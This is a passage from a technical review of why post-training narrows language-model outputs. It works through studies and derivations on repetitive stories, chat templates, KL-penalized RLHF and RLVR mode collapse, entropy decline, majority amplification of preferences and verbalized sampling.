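Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace one repetitive pattern back to the training data. They collected 20,000 stories by giving small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five simple requests, such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half contained a lighthouse.

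The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. The table shows how often two of the names occurred per million words. The last column combines the stories from all four models.

| Name | Contemporary novels | Fiction in Olmo's pre-training data | Fiction in its post-training data | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
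| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |

Both names are far more common in the post-training fiction than in the pre-training fiction. Most of the post-training stories came from datasets derived from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. "Elara" was absent from 2,700 contemporary novels, so it probably entered the data from an earlier chatbot's writing. Machine-written replies can pass on this sort of narrowing.

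But narrow data explain only part of the pattern. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo's post-training data, 3,053, or about 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words. In the supervised fine-tuning data, the share was 3.0%. A model that matched the fine-tuning data would use at least one of the words in about 3% of its stories, not 88%. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the data can't explain why they dominate the model's stories.

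Matching the data could still explain more than this comparison suggests, because the theorem applies to each prompt separately. A request for fan fiction about a particular cartoon largely determines the characters, so the replies to it are weak evidence of what should follow "Write a story". If the few replies to open-ended requests like "Write a story" were mostly about lighthouses, a well-fitted model would also answer those requests mostly with stories about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno counted words across all the stories regardless of the prompt, so their figures can't rule this out.

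Hamilton and Mimno suspect instead that later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and so toward inoffensive stories about lighthouse keepers. The 11 words do appear in a larger share of stories in the data for DPO (8.0%) and reinforcement learning (10.9%). But Hamilton and Mimno did not test the effect of removing these stories or any training stage.

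### Chat templates

Developers usually wrap fine-tuning examples in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that the template itself makes replies less varied. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template, and replies were less diverse with it in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. One of the models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had been trained with supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. On a story-completion task, the average embedding distance between its replies was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. Replacing the special markers with plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" recovered only part of the variety.

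One explanation is that the chat template signals which of the model's training distributions applies. In training, an assistant's reply always followed the template's markers, and text without them was mostly ordinary web text from pre-training. A well-fitted model should therefore produce narrower outputs after the markers, and prompting it without the template should restore some of the variety of its pre-training data.

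If the template only identified the kind of text, fine-tuning on the same replies without any template would make outputs from bare prompts narrow as well. Yun and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.2 3B and got mixed results. On one story task, the average distance was 0.36 for a model trained and prompted with the template, 0.47 for the same model given bare prompts, and 0.40 for a model trained and prompted without a template. These results fit the explanation fairly well. On another, the distances were 0.42, 0.55 and 0.53, so the model trained without a template stayed varied despite learning from the same replies. The template apparently has some effect beyond identifying the kind of text.

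The model trained with the template followed 31% of a benchmark's formatting instructions when prompted with it, but only 16% when prompted without it. Some of the variety gained by dropping the template only when prompting may therefore come from ignoring the request. The model trained and prompted without a template also followed 31%.

### What this means for the calibration claim

Memorization limits the practical use of the claim that cross-entropy calibrates diversity, because lowering the training loss can take a model further from the distribution its data was sampled from. It doesn't refute the claim, because it is an error that comes from training on a finite sample. A developer can detect memorization by checking whether the loss on unseen replies rises as outputs become more alike.

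When the fine-tuning data is narrow, the loss on unseen replies falls as the model's outputs become more alike. The theorem predicts this for a model that is becoming calibrated to a narrow target. Adding replies from the same source would make the model narrower, although an advocate of the data-shortage explanation could still call the problem a shortage of varied replies.

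## What does reinforcement learning do to the variety of outputs?

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's outputs less varied. Part of the drop in variety comes from the objective, because under common settings the best-scoring model puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. The rest comes from training on limited samples, which can eliminate good answers even when the best-scoring model would still produce them.

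### Maximizing reward alone

In supervised fine-tuning, the training replies have a spread that the model can match. Reinforcement learning has only a reward r(y) for each reply y the model generates, and the simplest objective is to maximize the average reward. Suppose a reward model scores answer B in the survey example at 1, and A and C at 0.9. A model that answers A, B and C as often as people do, in shares of 50, 30 and 20%, gets an average reward of 0.93. Moving any probability from A or C to B raises the average, so only a model that always answers B gets the maximum of 1. The R of that model is 1/0.38, or 2.63.

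Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if training tried every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the optimum would still be to produce the single best text every time.

If several answers share the top score, any way of dividing the probability among them earns the same expected reward. This is normal in RLVR, where a checker gives every correct solution a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always gives the same correct solution then scores as well as one that uses all of them. The reward in this case neither favors collapse nor prevents it.

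### The optimum with a KL penalty

With RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the objective for a model π becomes

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best model, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference model and leaves

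J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π\*. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence that a reply is good, and π\* is the posterior. They argue that the penalty explains how RLHF keeps the fluency and diversity of the original model. But strong evidence can make a posterior very narrow, and a small β turns even small differences in reward into strong evidence. The table shows the optimum for the survey example, starting from a reference model that matches people perfectly.

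| β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1 |
| 1 | 48.5% | 32.1% | 19.4% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 33.0% | 53.8% | 13.2% | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 17.1% | 76.0% | 6.9% | 1.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.008% | 99.99% | 0.003% | 2.63 |

At β = 1, the reward slightly increases diversity because it favors an answer that was not the most common. At β = 0.01, the model has almost completely collapsed. Skobelev and colleagues left open how far the objective's optimum is from the human collision probability. In this example, the gap is 0.62 at β = 0.01, and more data would not reduce it. DPO has the same optimum, so it can also cause this kind of collapse.

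### What sets the odds between two answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the optimum by comparing two answers at a time. Dividing π\*(y₁) by π\*(y₂) cancels Z, so

ln[π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds between them become about 2.7 to 1 when the penalty weight β is 0.1. The odds are about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01 and exceed 10⁴³ to 1 at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value. A learned reward model will rarely give two equally good stories exactly the same score, so with a weak penalty, even a meaningless difference in scores can nearly eliminate one of them. Biased or divided human preferences could also skew the scores consistently in one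 direction.

If two answers have the same reward, the last term is zero and their odds don't change. Two correct solutions that start with probabilities of 90% and 10% keep odds of 9 to 1 at any β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer one more likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they require every high-reward answer to have a high probability, which is a stricter standard than calibration to the reference model. The optimum keeps the reference model's relative shares among correct solutions, so R is 1 if the target is the reference model's mix of correct solutions, and 0.82/0.5 = 1.64 if the target is an even split. The objective therefore creates new collapse when rewards differ and the penalty is weak, but only preserves an existing imbalance when rewards are equal.

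When the rarer answer has the higher reward, one value of β makes the two equally likely. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the two best answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and their log-probabilities under the reference model were about −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. By the formula, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13, and the trained model's more likely answer did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With many good answers, this value of β can differ from pair to pair, so tuning β generally can't make them all common.

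### Does a KL penalty rule out collapse?

One objection is that the optimum can't be collapsed because every answer keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a formal corollary that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the optimum. This follows because exp(r/β) is never zero.

The premise is correct, but a model can give every answer a nonzero probability and still have very low diversity. In the last row of the survey table, all three answers remain possible, but a user would see answer A about once in 13,000 replies and answer C about once in 33,000. The corollary shows only that the model is not fully deterministic, which is much weaker than showing that its diversity is calibrated.

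The penalty allows this because it uses reverse KL, which only lightly penalizes dropping answers. A model that always answers B has a reverse KL of −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.01, the penalty subtracts 0.012 from the reward, while always choosing B adds 0.07.

The KL penalty does more to preserve variety in wording than variety in content. If the reference model gives a particular 500-token story a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, a model that always repeats that story loses 5 units of reward at β = 0.01. But if 30% of the reference model's stories are about lighthouses, a model that writes only about lighthouses loses 0.012, the same as for always answering B, provided its stories otherwise stay as varied as before. The penalty can therefore leave a model with many ways to phrase the same story.

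### Forward KL and a changed reward

Since forward KL heavily penalizes missing answers, an obvious remedy is to use it for the penalty instead of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this objective as

β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so the solutions at 90 and 10% again keep odds of 9 to 1. For unequal rewards, the collapse is more gradual but still occurs. In the survey example, answer B gets 54.8% at β = 0.1, 93.2% at β = 0.01 and 99.3% at β = 0.001.

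The usual description of forward KL as "mode-covering" applies when a model minimizes forward KL from a fixed target it can't match exactly. Combining a forward-KL penalty with a reward gives a different objective, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that its gradient is not a forward-KL gradient toward any fixed target. Training toward π\* with a true forward-KL loss would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from π\*. Even then, a sufficiently flexible model would end up at π\* and be just as narrow.

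GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward in a method they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It starts by setting a threshold for what counts as a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor z. The reward of every good answer y is then replaced by

r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

so an answer gets a larger bonus the rarer it was. For the solutions at 90 and 10%, with β = 0.1, the common one keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one gets 1 + 0.1 ln 9 = 1.22. Multiplying π_ref(y) by the exponential of the new reward over β cancels π_ref(y), so the optimum gives both solutions the same probability.

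Equal probabilities are suitable when searching for many different solutions, but not when simulating people. If all three survey answers counted as good, MARA would give each a probability of one third, with an R of 0.88. A developer who knew what share of people gave each answer could aim to match those shares by adding β times the logarithm of each answer's share to its reward.

In the first experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs across several penalty strengths ended up giving only one number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

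They also used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on user requests, and evaluated it on open-ended prompts. The table compares MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. The scores in the last column come from a second reward model.

| Training | Distinct answers | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
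| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The standard algorithms changed the number of distinct answers by much less than the standard error of about 0.25. Variety in wording rose, but variety in meaning fell. MARA raised the reward and the number of distinct answers but did not restore variety in meaning. In a drug-design task, it found 4 to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, with about the same structural variety overall. The evidence for MARA is therefore strongest in the two-number task, where the set of good answers is small and known.

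*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related change, which divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. At the optimum, an outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would have probabilities of 52.6% and 47.4%. A KL penalty can then keep the model close to its reference model without also having to prevent collapse.

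### Training without a penalty

Many RLVR systems have no KL penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it on the grounds that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or counterproductive. The amount of training then plays a similar role to β. In an idealized version of training, each step adds ηr(y) to the log-score of every reply y, where η is the step size. After k steps, the model's distribution is the starting one multiplied by exp(ηk r(y)) and rescaled. This is the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/(ηk), so training longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

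In this idealized process, equally rewarded answers still keep their original odds. The experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 shows that real training can behave differently. Most collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but some settled on 2. The optimum would have kept 1 more common than 2, so the runs that settled on 2 can't have reached it.

Finite sampling explains much of the difference. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common RLVR algorithm, generates a group of replies to each prompt. It then calculates each reply's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In a group of eight, a correct solution with a probability of 10% appears at least once 57% of the time, while one with a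 probability of 1% appears 8% of the time. A solution that doesn't appear earns no reward, and it tends to lose probability as training reinforces the others, which makes it even less likely to appear in the next group.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result, which they call selection bias, in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. The more probable a correct solution is at the start, the more likely it is to gain probability. They also describe a "reinforcement bias", meaning that a correct solution's gain is proportional to its starting probability. Only selection bias changes the mix of correct solutions, because proportional gains leave their ratios unchanged. For example, if two correct solutions rise from 45% and 5% to 90% and 10%, their odds are still 9 to 1.

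When all the replies in a group are correct, their advantages are all zero. GRPO without a KL penalty then gets no further signal from that prompt, and nothing restores the solutions the model has lost.

Gai and colleagues' remedy, DS-GRPO, adds a bonus for unlikely replies that are correct and a penalty for unlikely replies that are wrong. On math benchmarks, it raised the success rate over GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points on one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points within 64 attempts.

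### Models that can't represent the optimum

With binary rewards, as the penalty weight β goes to zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the correct ones scaled up in proportion. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. If a real model could reach that limit, a weak penalty would preserve the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

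Suppose a model tries algebra on a problem half the time and geometry the other half, and succeeds in 90% of the algebra attempts and 80% of the geometry attempts. Filtering out the failures leaves 45 correct algebra solutions for every 40 by geometry, so algebra's share rises only from 50% to 53%. But a model that can't tell in advance which attempts will fail can only change how often it uses each method. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the methods' average rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.01, the best such model then uses algebra about 22,000 times as often as geometry, even though both methods work well.

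Dymetman demonstrates a similar effect with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 valid. The trained model generates the third token based only on the second, so it can't compare the third with the first. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the valid sequences it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. With a still weaker penalty, its entropy falls to about 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the filtered model.

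The same restricted model could have come much closer to the filtered distribution. But when Dymetman fitted it by forward KL, only 39% of its output was valid, compared with almost 100% for the collapsed version. In this example, the model's abilities are so limited that it has to narrow its output to be accurate, so changing the divergence doesn't give both accuracy and diversity.

Lifting the restriction doesn't fully prevent collapse. Dymetman also trained a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly, and it still collapsed when β was small, because the early steps drove it toward a single valid sequence. Starting from a solution found with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse. So training can miss a good optimum even with exact gradients and no sampling error.

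### Success over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning.

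A model given many attempts at a problem may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is even less plausible for programming problems, because the code has to pass a series of tests.

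As training continued in one of their runs, average success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while success within 256 attempts fell. The model solved more problems almost every time, but there were also more problems it never solved within the attempts allowed. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Generating 32 replies per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly, as expected from the selection-bias argument, but the base model still performed better.

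Yue and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Success on a single attempt was about the same as without the penalty, but success within 128 attempts was much lower. Including a KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee diversity, though one setting isn't enough to conclude that penalties generally reduce it.

The number of attempts the base model needs to overtake the trained one varies widely. In a comparison by Gai and colleagues, GRPO led the base model by 10.3 points at 128 attempts and by 0.7 points at 2,048, fell behind at about 3,000, and trailed by 3.8 points at 8,192. DS-GRPO still led the base model by 1.6 points at 8,192 attempts, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the base model's abilities need not be the upper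 limit for the trained model.

These comparisons depend on how the models are sampled. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 for their main results, so a solution that training has made rare may never appear in the samples, even though the model still gives it some probability.

### The decline in entropy

Reinforcement learning also tends to reduce the entropy of a model's next-token choices. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on math and programming problems, without a KL penalty. Entropy fell to nearly zero in all their experiments. On average, 73% of the decline and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

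The change in entropy at each step depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Rewarding a token that is already likely concentrates the distribution further, while rewarding an unlikely token spreads it out. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training, so entropy kept falling. Early on, the covariance was positive partly because the tokens the model already favored were more often the right ones.

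They fitted the relation between performance and entropy H with the formula

performance = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and data. Setting H to zero gives a predicted ceiling of b − a. The ceiling applies only if nobody intervenes. When Cui and colleagues limited the updates to the tokens with the highest covariance, entropy stayed higher and the models did better at mathematics.

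*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the decline in entropy, and that the variety of the training data also affects how entropy changes. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that standard algorithms often drive entropy close to zero, and proposes rebalancing the updates that raise and lower it. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), an account of practical training problems, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

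Low entropy only partly explains why models trained with reinforcement learning solve fewer problems than their base models when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Given many attempts, it then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. Adding randomness to each token apparently doesn't bring back the solutions that training made rare.

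### Wrong answers, correct answers and strategies

As in supervised fine-tuning, removing wrong answers explains some of the lost variety, but not why a model can no longer solve problems it could solve before. On those problems, training has also removed correct answers or made them too rare to appear in the samples.

Success within many attempts is a weak measure of variety among correct solutions, because one correct solution counts as much as ten different ones. The experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 is more direct evidence, since both answers were correct and most runs lost one of them. Variety among correct solutions matters more on some tasks than on others. Gai and colleagues counted the different correct solutions per problem in four tasks and tested the effect of a reward for higher entropy. The reward lowered success within eight attempts by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which had an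 average of 1.5 solutions, and raised it by 3.4% on Countdown, an arithmetic game with an average of 15.7.

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, October 2026) presents evidence that training can eliminate whole strategies, not just different wordings of the same one. The paper defines a strategy as a group of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. Another language model sorted correct solutions to math problems by method, and solutions using the same method interacted much more strongly during training than solutions using different ones. The definition therefore roughly matches what a person would call a method.

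Huang and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR gradually concentrate on one strategy and that their accuracy can then drop suddenly. The drops occurred in both Qwen and Phi models, with three algorithms and two kinds of divergence penalty. Other strategies also became increasingly hard to elicit by prompting, so the models had not simply stopped using methods that were no longer necessary. The sudden drop is a more severe failure than the gradual narrowing in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where single-attempt accuracy kept rising.

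They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent the model from concentrating on one strategy if the difference in reward is large enough relative to β. In the example with algebra and geometry, if the two strategies start out equally common, a reward difference of 4.6 times β is enough to give the better one 99% of the probability. At β = 0.001, that is a difference in success rates of less than half a percentage point.

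Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several strategies for each training problem and keeps any one of them from growing much faster than the rest. It beat the other training methods they tested by up to 13.4 points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models. Mesh Learning both supplies strategies and balances them, so we can't attribute the improvement to preserving the model's original variety alone.

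## Do human preferences, rather than the algorithm, cause the narrowing?

Human preferences cause some of the narrowing, but mostly in combination with the algorithm. In RLHF and DPO, differences in reward come from people's choices between replies, and training with a weak KL penalty magnifies them. A modest majority preference, or a mild liking for familiar text, can lead the trained model to produce the preferred kind of reply almost every time. The usual reward also scores each reply separately, so training can't reward variety across replies even if every rater wants it.

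### From choices to rewards

To fit a reward model to human comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers reply y to reply y′ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

Fitting the reward model maximizes the average log-probability of the choices people made, which is the same as minimizing cross-entropy on those choices. With enough comparisons of the same two replies, the fitted probability that a person prefers y equals the share p of people who do, so the reward gap between them is ln[p/(1 − p)]. If 60% prefer y, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

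The reward model therefore preserves the division in people's preferences. The narrowing happens in the next step, where the KL-regularized optimum divides the reward gap by β and so raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives both replies the same probability, a 60/40 preference leads to odds of 1.5 to 1 at β = 1 and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal model gives reply y.

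| People who prefer y | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Relative to a 60/40 target, R is 1.86 at β = 0.1. Setting β to 1 doesn't solve this in general, because the optimum applies the preferences on top of whatever the reference model already favors. If the reference model also splits 60/40, the optimum at β = 1 produces y 69% of the time.

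### Majority amplification

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that with two possible replies, the optimal policy under both RLHF and DPO gives reply y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer y. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises these shares to a power between 10 and 100. The result extends to more replies if a single reward can describe the preferences, with p as the share of people who like y best. For the survey shares of 50, 30 and 20%, a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives answer A 99.4% of the time.

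Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagree. If 80% of raters recognize a correct answer and 20% make a mistake, a model that almost always gives the correct answer is better than one that is wrong as often as the raters. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. But the same calculation applies when people hold different opinions or like different stories, and the reward model can't distinguish error from taste using only the share of raters who prefer each answer.

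A single reward can also misrepresent groups with opposite tastes. Suppose 60% of people prefer hot curry to medium and medium to mild, while the other 40% have the reverse order. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts medium halfway between hot and mild, with a reward gap of 0.27 to each. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference model, a model asked for a curry recipe then chooses hot 93.4% of the time, medium 6.2% and mild 0.4%. Mild comes up less often than medium, even though 40% of people like mild best and nobody likes medium best. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

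### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for majority amplification. This needs some qualification, since removing the penalty would make the collapse complete. Their more specific point is that the penalty combines two quantities under one weight:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is low when the model writes text that the reference model finds likely, and the entropy H(π) is high when the model's replies are varied. A developer who raises β to get more variety therefore also ties the model more closely to the reference. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight, λ. The optimum becomes proportional to

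π_ref(y)^(β/λ) exp(r(y)/λ)

With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, a 60/40 preference produces a 60/40 split if the reference model is uniform, and 61/39 if the reference model already splits 60/40. For any λ, the result is the ordinary optimum with a temperature of λ/β applied to whole replies. Unlike token-by-token temperature, this never changes the order of replies by probability.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SPL and with DPO, and drew 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. In all nine pairs, SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature, and in six it also beat DPO combined with top-p, top-k or min-p sampling. On the hardest problems in a school math benchmark, SPL's success rate within 128 attempts was 10% higher than ordinary DPO's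 and 4% higher than DPO's at a raised temperature. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

These gains show that a separate entropy weight is useful, but not that SPL achieves proportional representation in practice. Quality fell at high values of λ, and SPL performed best between the ordinary objective and λ = 1. Slocum and colleagues also had no human replies to compare with, so we can't tell whether R came closer to 1.

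### A preference for typical text

Majority amplification requires people to prefer one reply to another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preferences narrow a model even when the replies are equally good, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a reply is. The reward becomes

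r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the reply's actual quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)]/β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the power is 3. Suppose three answers are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%. Cubing and rescaling these gives 78, 17 and 5%, so R rises from 1 to 1.69. Without the bias, equally good answers would keep their original odds at any β. The derivation assumes that the model used to measure typicality is also the reference model, but RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

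To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the reply to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were between 0.46 and 0.49.

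These estimates can't be used directly in the power 1 + α/β, because Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 for the per-token average corresponds to an α of about 0.003 for the whole reply. At β = 0.1, the power is then 1.03 instead of 6.7.

The bias may still strongly affect the kinds of replies a model gives. In the first estimate, being one standard deviation more typical than the other reply multiplied a reply's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of that size multiplies the trained model's odds of giving the more typical reply rather than the other by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. Training could therefore strongly favor conventional stories over unusual ones while still leaving many ways to word a conventional story.

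It is also unclear how much of the measured preference is bias. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or organization, and a clearer reply may be both more helpful and easier for a base model to predict. Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets with five base models and found that the preferred reply was more likely under the base model in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs. That comparison doesn't control for correctness, and the preferences in one of the datasets came from GPT-4 instead of people. A direct test would be to remove the typicality term from the reward, retrain the model and see whether its outputs become more varied. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting the reward model to future work.

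### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling, a way around the collapse that needs no training. Instead of asking a model for one joke about coffee, the user asks for, say, five, with the probability of each. A model that always gives its most likely reply would repeat the same joke when asked for one, but it can offer some variety when asked for five, because the most likely reply is then a list of different jokes.

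The table shows averages over several models. The diversity scores are 100 × (1 − average embedding similarity). The last row gives the share of known valid answers that the models found in 100 tries at questions such as "Name a US state".

| Measure | One answer at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Diversity of stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
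| Diversity of jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Most of the improvement from verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well accounts for about a third of the total gain for poems and less for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking a model for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling.

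Some of the gain from list prompts comes simply from asking for several different answers at once. If a model produced the same five jokes in every list, two jokes drawn at random from different lists would match only a fifth of the time, whereas two jokes from a model that always told the same one would match every time. So list prompts can raise measured diversity without recovering the distribution the model learned in pre-training.

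Other evidence suggests that they do recover some of that distribution. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, its answers had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a large pre-training corpus. When asked directly for one state, a model answered California 95% of the time. When writing poems, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model trained with DPO kept 24% of its base model's diversity with ordinary prompts and 67% with verbalized sampling.

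### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared how a model describes a distribution with how it samples from it in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave the correct shares. On its own, the correct description is weak evidence that the model has information its samples don't reflect, because the prompt stated the shares.

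Jang and colleagues' survey experiment is more informative because the prompts didn't contain the answer. It used 100 questions with five-point scales from Pew surveys of Americans. In one condition, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, education and party. In the other, it estimated in a single call the percentage of the population that would choose each option. The total variation distance from the real survey results was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the estimated percentages.

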